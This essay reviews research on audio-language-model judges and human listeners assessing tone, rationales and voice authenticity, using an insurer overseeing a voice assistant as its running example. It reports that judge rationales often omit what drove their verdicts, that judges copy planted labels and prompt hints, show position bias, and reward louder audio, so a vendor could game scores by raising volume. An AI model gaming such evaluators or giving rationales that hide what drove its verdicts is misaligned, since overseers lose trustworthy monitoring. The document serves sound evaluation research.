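All of these comparisons put two clips side by side, but an overseer usually has one recording of a call. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) designed an audit that tests a judge on the same material both in pairs and one clip at a time.

Each item contains one transcript, two spoken deliveries of it, and two replies, each suited to one delivery. In an invented example, a caller says "I need to cancel the policy" angrily in one recording and sadly in the other. The reply suited to the angry caller promises to cancel the policy without delay. The reply suited to the sad caller says there is no rush and offers help with the paperwork. Neither reply names the emotion, and the transcript gives no reason to prefer either one.

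In pointwise judging, the judge receives one recording and both replies, and chooses the reply that fits. In pairwise judging, it receives both recordings and both replies, and matches each reply to a recording. Guessing scores 50% either way. The single-turn part of the audit has 189 such items, which give 378 pointwise questions, one for each recording. The emotions are anger, sadness, surprise and neutrality.

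Miller and colleagues tested eleven judges, first with a plain prompt and then with a cue to focus only on tone of voice and not on words. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Pointwise, no cue | Pairwise, no cue | Pointwise, tone cue | Pairwise, tone cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55.2% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52.4% | 79.4% | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.1% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 86.0% |
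| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.1% | 74.3% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 57.1% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 54.1% |

The other five were GPT-4o-mini, Nova-2-Pro, Phi-4-Multimodal, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Voxtral-Small-24B, and most of their scores were close to chance in both formats. Gemini-2.5-Pro's pairwise figures are less certain than the rest because they cover only about half the items.

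Without the cue, Gemini-3-Pro's pointwise score had a 95% range of 50.1% to 60.1%, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. Its pairwise score was 29 points higher, so the recordings clearly contained a difference that the model could use, but the model mostly failed to use it when given only one recording.

### Why success at comparison does not carry over

The same judge can do well at one format and badly at the other. Suppose it prefers the gentle reply by 3 points whatever the caller sounds like, and the sound shifts this preference by 1 point in the right direction. For the sad recording, the gentle reply leads by 3 + 1 = 4 points, and the judge correctly chooses it. For the angry recording, it still leads by 3 − 1 = 2 points, so the judge chooses it again, this time wrongly, and its pointwise score is 50%.

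In the pairwise format, the judge only has to match the gentle reply to the recording where that reply has the larger lead. Since 4 is more than 2, it gets the match right and scores 100%. More generally, if b is the fixed preference and d is the shift due to the sound, the judge gets both pointwise questions right only when d is greater than the size of b. It gets the pairwise question right whenever d is greater than zero, because b is added equally to both leads and cancels out.

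Nobody has shown that the Gemini models work this way, but the audit does not rule it out. Miller and colleagues had a language model rate the replies and concluded that their quality was balanced. Yet the two replies in an item typically differed by one point out of five on both relevance and naturalness, which could be enough to create a fixed preference. The pairwise format also gives the judge a hint, because a judge that receives both recordings can tell that the words are identical and that only the delivery can decide the match.

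The insurer has no second recording of the same caller saying the same words in another tone, so a judge that scored 84% on the pairwise test could still be little better than chance on the insurer's calls. Pairwise scores are still relevant if the overseer is comparing two recordings, such as two versions of the assistant reading the same line.

### Three probes and eight outcomes

A wrong pointwise answer could mean that the judge did not detect the emotion, or that it did not know which reply suited that emotion. Miller and colleagues separate these possibilities with two extra questions about each item. The perception probe (P) plays the recording and asks which of two emotions it expresses. The mapping probe (O, for "oracle") supplies the transcript and the correct emotion as text, and asks which reply fits. The judgment (J) is the ordinary pointwise question. Each has a right and a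 wrong answer, which gives eight possible outcomes:

| Perception (P) | Mapping (O) | Judgment (J) | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Full-stack failure | The judge fails at every step |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Perception bottleneck | It could choose the reply but misidentifies the emotion |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Mapping bottleneck | It identifies the emotion but not the fitting reply |
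| Right | Right | Wrong | Potemkin failure | It can do both parts but not the whole task |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Accidental success | It reaches the right answer despite failing both parts |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Perception shortcut | It is right without identifying the emotion |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Mapping shortcut | It is right despite failing to match the reply when told the emotion |
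| Right | Right | Right | Reliable judgment | It succeeds at both parts and the whole task |

A "Potemkin" is a convincing front with nothing behind it. Potemkin outcomes made up 26% of single-turn items for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 25% for Gemini-3-Flash and 19% for Gemini-3-Pro. Even when Gemini-3-Pro answered both probes correctly, it got the judgment wrong 26% of the time. Based on these two figures, roughly 54% of its judgments were reliable.

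GPT-4o failed at an earlier step, recognizing the emotion. With the tone cue, it identified the emotion from the recording only 59.0% of the time, but chose the fitting reply 92.6% of the time when told the emotion. A prompt explaining which replies suit an angry caller would do little for this judge, because the judge mostly can't tell that the caller is angry.

The names describe patterns over many items better than they describe any single answer. Every question has two options, so a judge that always guessed would land in each of the eight rows 12.5% of the time, including the "reliable" one. GPT-4o landed in the "reliable" row 37% of the time. Given its accuracy on each of the three answers, it would have landed there a little under 30% of the time by chance if the answers were independent.

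Miller and colleagues also tested a way to avoid Potemkin failures. They wrote each judge's own guess at the emotion beside the transcript, then asked for the fitting reply from text alone. With the tone cue, this raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 60.1% to 78.4% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.7% to 77.0%. The insurer could use this method to check whether its assistant responds suitably to upset callers. But the second step uses only the text of the assistant's reply, so the check would still pass "Take all the time you need" even if the voice sounded impatient.

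### When the timing matters

Pressure on the cancellation line builds over several turns. The audit's longer task is closer to this, with 500 pairs of conversations averaging about ten turns. The two conversations in each pair have the same words before the final reply, but the user starts to sound frustrated at different points, after the assistant has failed at different requests. The right reply addresses the failure that caused the frustration.

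Every judge was close to chance on the pointwise version. With a cue to look for the change in tone and its cause, Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.4% pairwise but 53.0% pointwise, and Gemini-3-Pro scored 66.4% pairwise and 51.6% pointwise. Five human annotators, working pointwise on samples of 50 items each, scored between 88% and 92%.

Failure to recognize emotions explains only part of this. With the same cue, Gemini-3-Pro correctly labeled the emotion of 88.9% of individual turns. Given the correct emotions as text, it still chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52.3% of the time. The models had trouble working out what had caused the change of tone. A judge might therefore flag that a caller became upset but fail to connect this with the assistant's third interruption.

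### Synthetic speech, real speech and newer models

Miller and colleagues used synthetic voices for most of the audit because software can repeat a sentence in another tone without changing a word. Judges might handle real emotion better than synthetic emotion, so the team also ran the single-turn task with the original recordings of human actors in place of the synthetic users. Each judge's distribution over the eight outcomes stayed much the same, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

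This is good evidence that the synthetic voices did not cause the failures, but the recordings were of actors reading lines, not of distressed customers. Miller and colleagues had switched to synthetic speech because they found that the actors often failed to express the emotions clearly. Some of the synthetic items may be ambiguous too. Human annotators scored from 62% to 100% on the single-turn task, with the lowest scores coming from non-native English speakers. Gemini-3-Pro scored 65.3% with the tone cue, which is within that range but far below the best annotators.

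Other studies support the audit's main finding with natural recordings. ParaPairAudioBench uses human speech, as does Li and colleagues' pain study, whose speakers were reacting to actual cold water. In the pain study, even pairwise comparison didn't help. Given two clips of the same speaker saying the same sentence, the seven models were between 40.9% and 52.4% accurate at choosing the one more likely to express pain. OpenAI's gpt-realtime chose the second clip all 208 times. Success at comparing pairs of clips with acted emotions therefore may not extend to subtler states.

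On the cancellation line, the objection applies mainly to the caller's voice. The assistant's voice is synthetic, so tests on synthetic speech are, if anything, closer to what the insurer needs to judge. The larger difference is that the audit varies how the user speaks and checks whether the reply fits, rather than varying the assistant's delivery and checking whether it was pushy. A judge that responds to the assistant's voice may also respond to the wrong features of it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that speech judges reward louder audio.

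These results apply only to the models named, and later models may well do better. Between Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, pointwise accuracy with the tone cue rose by about five points, although the ranges for the two scores overlap. The newest Google models tested, gemini-3.5-flash and gemini-3.1-pro-preview, appear only in the pain study, and none of the studies tested OpenAI's GPT-Live-1. An insurer considering a newer judge could test it on the assistant's own sentences, each recorded once at an easy pace and once in a hurry, and give the judge one recording at a time.

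## Reasons and measurements in a judge's report

An insurer that can't tell whether its judge used the sound may ask the judge to explain its verdicts. Suppose the judge passes the cancellation call and writes, "The assistant speaks warmly and gives the caller time, so there is no pressure." An overseer can read this rationale in seconds, but a rationale can fail in two ways. The judge may have settled on the verdict first and written the reasons afterward. Or the verdict may follow from the reasons, but the reasons misdescribe the sound or omit the part of it that influenced the verdict. The rationale here fails in the second way, because it says the assistant gave the caller time when the assistant spoke again at every pause.

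### Whether the verdict follows from the reasons

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on the stated reasons by altering those reasons. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this with Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*. Each model received a clip, reasoned step by step and answered a question about it. The researchers then reworded the reasoning, cut it short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with dummy text, and asked for the answer again. Rewording changed almost no answers. The other edits changed more answers as they damaged more of the reasoning, which should not happen if the answers were fixed before the reasoning began. Dummy text might change answers just by disrupting the model, so the inserted mistakes are better evidence.

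The same models did worse when the researchers tampered with the sound. Another language model rated how closely the reasoning about a damaged clip matched the reasoning about the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). When the clip was completely silent, Audio Flamingo 3 still averaged 3.65 on one set of questions. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it could hear nothing, but still averaged 3.39 on the same set. Reasoning that changes little when the sound is removed can't depend much on the sound, though these ratings don't measure how much the models invented.

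An overseer with only the text can check whether the verdict fits the reasons. That is the part these models already do fairly well.

### Changing one thing in the sound

An experimenter has to know what influenced a judge's verdict to tell whether its rationale mentions that influence. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo and colleagues made this possible by changing one property of the speech at a time. They tested Gemini-2.5-pro, Gemini-3.1-pro and four models trained to rate speech: UniSRM, SQ-LLM and two versions of SpeechJudge. One SpeechJudge version outputs only a number, so the comparisons and rationales come from the other five models.

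For loudness, the team raised or lowered the volume of 80 synthetic sentences. An increase of 6 decibels (dB) doubles the height of the sound wave without changing its shape. For content richness, the team made 149 pairs in which one voice expressed the same meaning, once in plain wording and once in fuller wording. For emotion, it used 800 recordings of ten speakers, each reading 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, all at equal loudness.

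The judges heard each pair in both orders. A win for the changed clip counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a judge with no preference averages 0.5. Fifteen people rated 60 of the pairs for comparison:

| Change to the clip | Average of five judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Happy instead of neutral | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 0.403 | 0.217 |

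All five judges preferred the louder clip and the richer wording. Length alone does not explain the preference for richer wording. Plain sentences padded with silence to the length of the richer ones averaged 0.41 against the unpadded versions, and plain sentences spoken twice averaged 0.46. Telling Gemini-3.1-pro to ignore length barely lowered its preference for richer wording, from 0.701 to 0.695.

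Scores for single clips often did not show these preferences. SQ-LLM gave the louder and quieter versions identical scores when it rated them separately, but favored the louder one at 0.591 when it was given both together.

### When people make the same mistake

People preferred the louder clips slightly more than the judges did. The two clips contain the same performance and differ only in volume, so neither is better speech. The agreement therefore shows that people and judges share a weakness, but a developer who validated a judge only by its agreement with people would count it as a success.

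One could object that the louder versions may have been easier to hear, since the original clips were about 7 dB quieter than the level the team used for the emotion recordings. That would be a reason to set both clips to the same level before judging, as Huo and colleagues recommend. Otherwise a vendor could improve its assistant's score by turning up the output.

Wording and emotion need a different argument because they can affect how good speech sounds. Human preference is a reasonable standard for them, so a gap between judges and people is evidence of a fault in the judges. Although the gap for wording is based on only 18 pairs, it is fairly secure, because the 95% range for people is 0.464 to 0.627, well below the judges' 0.707. For sad speech, people and judges had the same preference, but people's was stronger.

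### What the rationales left out

Huo and colleagues next listed words for each change, such as "loud", "quiet" and "volume", and counted how often the rationales used them. They checked loudness only in UniSRM. None of its rationales contained those direct words, and 0.94% contained "amplitude", "dB" or "level". All of its rationales contained broad terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". In the wording test, between 0% and 3% of the rationales from three judges mentioned length, and none called either clip richer.

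The loudness figure is weak evidence that the judge's rationales lack candor. UniSRM's preference for the louder clip was 0.575, which could arise if loudness changed the outcome of 7.5% of the comparisons. A fully candid judge might then mention loudness in only 7.5% of its rationales.

Silence gives a much clearer case. When the team added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM's preference for that clip fell to 0.069. The silence must have changed the verdict in at least 43% of those comparisons, yet only 1.25% of UniSRM's rationales in the silence tests mentioned padding or the start or end of the clip. An overseer who read them would have seen remarks about naturalness and would not have learned that trimming the silence would reverse many of the verdicts.

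Repetition was easier to notice. Four judges mentioned it in 5.7% to 27.9% of their rationales when one clip contained the same sentence twice.

A word count has limits, since a judge might write "clear" because a clip is loud. Some rationales describe the sound correctly and still mislead. One SpeechJudge rationale gave a neutral reading of a sentence 9 out of 10 and a sad reading of it only 2 out of 10, because the sad one was flat and slow, with long pauses. Those differences were probably real, but the rationale described them as robotic and didn't mention that the speaker might be sad. A judge that makes this mistake could give an assistant a lower score for speaking softly to a bereaved caller.

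### Turning measurements into a report

Some systems measure the sound first and give the results to a language model as text. *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TRACE, which compares two spoken replies to a request. Software transcribes each reply and measures its pitch, loudness and speaking rate, and models score its emotion, accent and sound quality. The results go into a structured file. In one published example, the file lists a mean pitch of 139 Hz, a rate of 170 words a minute, and an emotion score of 1.0 for "neutral" and 0 for every other emotion.

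A text model reads the files for both replies but never receives the audio. It judges content, voice quality and paralinguistics separately, each time choosing one reply or calling both good or both bad. A fixed rule then combines the three verdicts. An overseer can see every number the model received. The method cost about a third as much as sending the audio to GPT-4o.

On two test sets, SpeakBench and S2S-Arena, TRACE's overall verdicts matched a human rater's 68.6% and 57.0% of the time, compared with 61.1% and 47.5% for a judge that heard the audio. On paralinguistics, however, TRACE scored only 39.6% and 48.1%. A judge that always answered "both bad" would have scored 77% and 55% on that dimension, because the raters had marked both replies as bad in 383 of SpeakBench's 497 pairs and 173 of S2S-Arena's 314. On S2S-Arena, the same fixed answer would also have matched TRACE's overall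 accuracy. Such a judge would be useless for finding a good reply, but the comparison suggests that TRACE's file contains little information about tone.

When Chandra and colleagues removed the emotion scores, overall accuracy on S2S-Arena fell from 57.0% to 42.4%, but accuracy on SpeakBench's paralinguistics rose from 39.6% to 46.2%. Anyone can check a speaking rate with a transcript and a clock, whereas an emotion score such as "Neutral: 1.0" is another model's judgment, and the text model has no way to detect when that judgment is wrong.

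### Generated evidence

GSRM, a judge from Meta that rates how human a voice sounds, produces reports that look even more like measurements. To create its training data, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) located every vowel in a recording, measured its pitch, loudness and duration, and sorted the values into levels from "very low" to "very high". GPT-4o turned these levels into a written log of strengths and problems. The researchers then showed GPT-4o the human ratings and asked it to explain how the log supported them, so it knew the score before writing each justification.

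The judge is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, trained to produce the log, the justification and the ratings from raw audio. It doesn't run the measuring software, so when it reports "very high pitch variation" in a word, it is predicting what such a log would contain, and the prediction may be wrong.

In one sample report, the judge rated a recording between 3 and 5 on a five-point scale for expressiveness, intonation, pacing and fillers, and found no mispronunciation. It then gave an overall score of 2, citing uneven expressiveness and pacing. That score matched the human rating, but a reader could hardly have derived it from the judge's reasons.

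The scores are still useful. They correlated with human ratings at 0.401 and 0.465 on two test sets, and when Shen and colleagues used them to train a voice model, people preferred the new version's naturalness in 82% of comparisons. Training the judge without the log lowered the correlation by about 0.08, so writing the log seems to help the judge, though this doesn't show that every line in it is accurate.

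### When the judge copies the label

A judge that receives both the audio and a written report could use one to correct the other. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six judges did so. The study used 240 recordings of actors expressing eight emotions. Each recording had a written report similar to TRACE's, with phrases such as "mean pitch is high". Some reports also included an emotion label from a specialist classifier that was right 80% of the time.

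Given descriptions of the sound but no label or audio, the judges named the emotion correctly 13% to 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the classifier's label was added, five of the six scored exactly 80%, apparently because they copied it. The researchers then supplied the audio with a deliberately wrong label. Five judges fell to 10% or below, including Gemini-3-Flash, which had scored 47% from the audio alone. The sixth, Audio-Flamingo-3, fell from 68% to 38%.

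Four judges almost always rejected a wrong label about which language the speaker used. Park and colleagues conclude that judges ignore a false label when they can recognize the attribute from the audio. But the reports also included a transcript, and most of the judges could identify the language almost perfectly from the transcript alone. The result shows that a judge can reject a false label when it has strong evidence against it, but that evidence may have been the transcript rather than the audio.

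Claims elsewhere in the prompt can have a similar effect. GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion 45% of the time when the emotion was stated after the question, and 99% of the time when it was given as a hint in the scoring instructions. If the insurer includes the sister's complaint in the judge's instructions, a finding of pressure may partly reflect the complaint.

A judge's choice between two clips can depend more on their order than on their content. In tests that joined two clips into one recording and then swapped their order, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position after every swap on all four tasks, so its accuracy was 50%. Gemini-3-Flash kept the same position in only 5% of swaps when one clip was noisy and the other clean, but in 42% when the question was which sounded more natural. A judge that always picks the second clip can still cite that clip's warm intonation as a reason,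 so an overseer should check whether the choice changes when the order is swapped before reading the judge's reasons.

### Screening measurements against human ears

An accurate measurement can have little to do with what people hear. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *SpeechCritic* before giving any measurements to a judge. Listeners heard an English original and two Japanese versions, much as if they were choosing a dub, then compared the versions on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts such as clicks and cutoffs.

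The team screened 14 candidate measurements using 315 human-labeled comparisons and, for some candidates, small listening tests with experts. It mainly tested whether each measurement predicted the human verdicts on comparisons held back from the fitting. The baseline used only how often people chose each answer. For timing, a measure of how well the duration and loudness pattern matched the original raised the average F1 score from 18.6% to 54.7%. For emotion, the best measure raised it from 19.2% to 36.0%. No measurement beat the baseline for artifacts, so the judge received no hint about them.

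Experts found emotion2vec, which TRACE uses for emotion scores, unreliable on Japanese speech. DNSMOS, a sound-quality model that TRACE also uses, was not selected for assessing artifacts. Both might do better on English or on another task, which is a reason to repeat the screening for each use.

The researchers converted the surviving measurements into probabilities and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro as hints that it could override after listening. The model's agreement with people on the five dimensions rose by 6.3 points, but its choice of the better version overall did not detectably change.

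They also asked people to compare rationales after hearing the audio. In one comparison, raters preferred the evidence in one judge's longer rationales 13 times, preferred the evidence in another judge's shorter ones twice, and called ten ties. The longer rationales had an advantage mainly where the verdicts contained mistakes. This only weakly suggests that detail can make an error persuasive, because raters who saw the same pair again repeated their overall preference just 27% of the time, no better than picking at random from the three options. A language model that graded the rationales from the text alone was close to chance at predicting which ones people would find better grounded.

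### What makes a reason checkable

These are some statements an overseer might find in a machine report:

| Statement | Where it comes from | What could show it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "170 words per minute" | Software that counts words and seconds | A second count |
| "Neutral: 1.0" | An emotion classifier | Nothing in the file; the classifier needs testing on known cases |
| "Very high pitch variation" in one word | GSRM's prediction | Measuring the pitch of that word |
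| "The prosody is natural" | A judge's general impression | Nothing in particular |

A useful reason includes a place in the recording, a property that someone else can measure there, and a prediction that would fail if the reason were false. For the cancellation call, a judge might write that at 2:14 the assistant starts speaking 0.4 seconds before the caller stops, and that it speaks at 210 words a minute instead of its usual 165. The overseer can go to 2:14 and measure the overlap and the pace. If the caller had already stopped, or the pace was ordinary, the reason is false even if it sounds convincing.

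A language model can invent a time stamp. SpeechCritic instructs its judge not to make up time stamps or measurements, and to point to a word or phrase instead. Ordinary alignment software can then find when the assistant said those words.

A judge's stated reason can be true without having caused its verdict, and the prediction helps test whether it did. If haste and interruption led the judge to report pressure, it should stop reporting pressure when the assistant says the same line at 165 words a minute after the caller has finished. The insurer can create that version and run the judge several times on both it and the original to allow for random variation. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was not necessary for it. The judge may have reacted to the words or to the stress on "lose", which might have been enough without the haste.

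## What human listeners can check, and how a transcript changes what they hear

If a judge flags the cancellation call, or the transcript contains an "okay" that the caller may never have said, someone at the insurer will have to listen to the passage and decide. That person will probably judge tone better than the audio-language models do, but will still make many mistakes. Reading the transcript first can also make them hear words that nobody spoke.

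### Pace, pronunciation and naturalness

The two human annotators in Manakul and colleagues' study averaged 76.2% across six tasks. They did best at deciding whether two clips came from the same speaker (83.0%) and worst at deciding whether two pronunciations of a word matched (69.5%). They scored 71.0% on judging the naturalness of synthetic English speech, the same as GPT-4o-Audio with the improved prompt.

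Some of these errors may only reflect a difference in taste, because earlier listeners' ratings determined which clip counted as more natural. Judging speaking rate depends less on taste, but people still did it more accurately in Jeon and colleagues' test, where both clips contained the same sentence. A reviewer deciding whether the assistant rushed the caller would therefore benefit from hearing the same line at the assistant's usual pace.

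### Real voices and cloned ones

An overseer may also have to decide whether a voice is real. A caller who disputes a recorded "yes" could say the voice is a clone, and a voice model could in principle imitate the caller.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and tested 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They typically gave that answer for only about 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" to everything.

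The other group knew that some voices were artificial and had heard two examples of each kind. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They did better on longer clips and unscripted speech, which is mildly encouraging for anyone reviewing whole calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most tests of this kind use short clips without context.

A larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), found that people have become more suspicious of real speech. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with clips from 138 voice systems. Players recognized 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but they accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. The sources of real speech also changed between the games (one dates from 2022), so growing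 distrust may not explain the whole drop.

False alarms at this rate make a listener's suspicion nearly useless when fakes are rare. Suppose 50 recordings in 1,000 are fake. At the rates in the 2026 game, listeners would flag about 36 of the fakes and 341 of the 950 real recordings, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. The game showed players difficult fakes more often, so listeners might catch more than 36 outside it, but they would still flag the 341 real recordings.

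Practice helps a little. The players learned the right answer after every clip, and accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that difference may be because weaker players quit sooner. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved performance only slightly.

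Müller and Choong also ran their own detection software on the clips, and it was right 94.5% of the time. Such detectors often do much worse on voice systems they were not trained on. People who know the speaker may have an advantage over both the software and strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers may not convince a partner or close friend. If the caller's identity is in doubt, the sister who complained could be a better listener than anyone at the insurer, although she has a stake in the answer.

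### Comparing two strangers' voices

In some court cases, a judge or jury decides by ear whether two recordings are of the same person. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people do this under the conditions of a real case. Each of the 61 pairs of recordings had about 15 seconds of a noisy phone call and 15 seconds of an interview in an echoing room. For each pair, listeners judged whether the voices were more likely to sound as they did if one man was speaking or if two were, and wrote down how many times more likely.

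The researchers scored these answers with a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. On this measure, 104 of the 169 listeners did no better than a system that always answers "equally likely". The 104 included 30 of the 53 Australians, who knew the accent, and 41 of the 55 Spanish speakers. All 169 did worse than an automatic system from the researchers' own laboratory.

This doesn't mean that most listeners were guessing. Someone who was right 70% of the time but always answered "100 times more likely" would also score worse than the system that gives no information, because the score heavily penalizes being that confident in the 30% of answers that were wrong. The automatic system was right 87% of the time, more often than any listener. The listeners were paid online workers, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have been inattentive.

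Listeners' advance estimates of their own accuracy poorly predicted their results, and most of the Australians overestimated themselves. About half of the English-speaking listeners rated their general ability to identify speakers lower after the test than before it, although nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

An overseer can't fix the problem by correcting for one general bias either. More than 90% of these listeners were more inclined than the automatic system to hear two different speakers, but *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* reports a lean toward "same" when both speakers were young or both were women.

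Another 57 listeners, all from North America, saw the automatic system's answer for each pair and its record on known cases. They did better than the North Americans who had only listened, but none beat the system on the main measure. On plain accuracy, one matched it and one beat it by two points, but most would have scored higher by copying its answers.

That advice depends on the system being good, which the researchers had established by testing it on similar recordings. An insurer with an untested judge can't assume the judge is good. The result also suggests that a machine's number can change what people conclude from listening, so a wrong number could presumably mislead them.

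In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Bali, Basu and colleagues, 2024), groups that conferred gave better answers than individuals. The study gave 12 of the same pairs to 23 groups of five to twelve people. Each person answered privately before the group conferred and agreed on an answer. The agreed answers were also better than a simple average of the private ones.

The automatic system still beat 18 of the 23 groups on the main measure. It beat only about half of them on plain error rate, although the researchers had favored pairs that were hard for the system when selecting the test material. For a disputed call, it may be worth paying two or three reviewers to write down their own answers before discussing them.

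### Accounts written by ear

A reviewer usually has to report what happened in a call as well as answer a question about it. In *Beyond Transcripts*, Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) asked people to summarize 13 phone conversations of about five minutes each. Some people worked from the recordings and others from human-made transcripts. A language model then compiled a list of key facts from all the summaries and counted how many each summary contained.

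Summaries written from audio contained 19% of the key facts, compared with 38% for those written from transcripts. They were also about half as long, so they included about as many key facts for their length. Listeners may leave out details that would take effort to find again in the recording.

When a new annotator revised an audio-based summary using only the audio, the share of key facts rose to 41%, not significantly different from the 44% for transcript-based summaries edited in a similar way. Further rounds of editing made no significant difference. When editors had both the audio and the transcript, the share for audio-based summaries rose only to 26%.

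The researchers suspect that handling two sources at once was too much for the annotators. A second group of annotators, who had quicker training, did the repeated editing by ear, so some of the difference may come from differences between the groups.

Annotators who had summarized a transcript could revise their summaries after hearing the recording, but they added only about 1% and deleted about 1%, and the share of key facts did not change. This raises doubts about the usual practice of reading first and listening afterward.

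The transcripts were good, so the recording may have added few facts. Or the annotators may have considered the matter settled once they had read the transcript. Chaparala and colleagues didn't measure whether the summaries captured tone, so we can't tell from their study whether annotators who read the transcript first missed it.

### The Bain recording

A suggestion, such as a transcript read beforehand, can also change what a listener hears. This effect is called priming. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) describes the best-known example, which comes from a murder case in New Zealand.

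In 1994 David Bain made an emergency call to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered. A year later a court convicted him of the murders and sentenced him to life in prison. Most of the call is easy to understand, and nobody at the trial thought a four-second stretch of heavy breathing was significant.

Bain eventually won a retrial, held in 2009. While the police were preparing a digital copy of the call, an officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. The prosecution wanted to play the call to the jury with those words in the transcript.

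Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer had misheard, but disagreed about what, if anything, Bain had said. After long legal argument, the jury heard the call without the four seconds and found Bain not guilty.

In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) used the recording to explore what could have happened if the jury had heard those seconds and read the officer's version. The 190 participants heard the whole call, learned about the case in stages and gave a verdict. Almost none of them heard the confession without being prompted.

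Once the transcript suggested what to hear, many participants heard it, and they kept hearing it after receiving evidence that the transcript was wrong. This affected their verdicts, and the researchers concluded that a caution from the judge would probably not undo the effect. The verdicts may also have depended on how trustworthy the caller initially sounded, so an assistant's pleasant voice may bias the people reviewing it.

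### Two rival phrases

Participants in the 2011 study knew about the murders, and that knowledge may have partly influenced what they heard. Fraser and Kinoshita left the story out of a later experiment. Fifty students heard 15 seconds of the call, with a transcript of the lines around the breathing and a gap where the breathing was. They first listened without any suggestion about what the gap contained. Then the researchers told them that some people hear a certain phrase there, let them listen again as often as they liked, and asked whether the speaker might have said it.

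Half the students received "I shot the prick" first and then "I can't breathe", a more plausible phrase that some experts had tentatively proposed. The other half received them in the opposite order. Nobody had heard the confession before it was suggested, but about half of each group accepted it once it was. Among those who received it first, nearly everyone who accepted it expressed confidence, and all but one of them changed their minds when they received the second phrase.

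"Might have said" is a fairly low bar, so these figures probably overstate how many people would have sworn to the phrase. But the order of the phrases shows that having a better alternative in mind did not protect listeners, and the wording of the question can't explain that away. In the second group, 84% accepted "I can't breathe", and about half of the group then accepted a confession that sounds quite different.

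This experiment suggests that if an insurer tries to guard against errors by showing its reviewer transcripts from two recognizers side by side, the second transcript may simply give the reviewer another phrase to hear in the recording.

### A phrase invented for the experiment

Fraser (2017), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, tested a phrase with no connection to any case, using a minute of very poor covert audio from an Australian murder trial. Seventy-six people first wrote down whatever they could hear. Their versions differed widely. Where one person heard something about a cheque, others heard about a barbecue, mortgages or the Amish.

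Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners to find the words "Adelaide bank account", which she had made up because they loosely fitted some of the syllables. All 37 reported hearing the phrase, and 25 (68%) said they definitely heard it. Only one of the 76 listeners had written it unprompted.

The other 39 listeners had to find "At the start we made a pact", a phrase from the police transcript that had helped to convict the defendant. Earlier research had shown that this phrase was wrong too. Eleven of the 39 (28%) located it in the expected part of the recording, and six of those were definite.

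The invented phrase probably did better because it fitted the sound. Nineteen people had written "bank account" unprompted, though not "Adelaide". The 100% is therefore less alarming, since many listeners needed little prompting. But a recognizer's errors are also likely to fit the sound.

The suggestion also changed what people heard elsewhere in the recording. In the first 15 seconds, before the part where the phrase seemed to fit, 3% of listeners wrote "bank" when they had been given no suggestion. Among those who were given "Adelaide bank account" and transcribed the recording again, 37% did. Some commented that they could hear more now that they knew the subject. On the cancellation line, a single wrong word such as "upgrade" near the start of a transcript might similarly change what a reviewer hears in the rest of the call.

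### Sounds that contain no words

Speech recognizers sometimes write words where nobody spoke, so it matters whether people can also hear words in audio that contains no speech. In *Forensic audio in context*, Clements describes a 2020 experiment on a recording from a true-crime documentary. The filmmakers claimed that enhancing the recording had revealed four incriminating phrases, but phonetic analysis found almost nothing in it that resembled speech.

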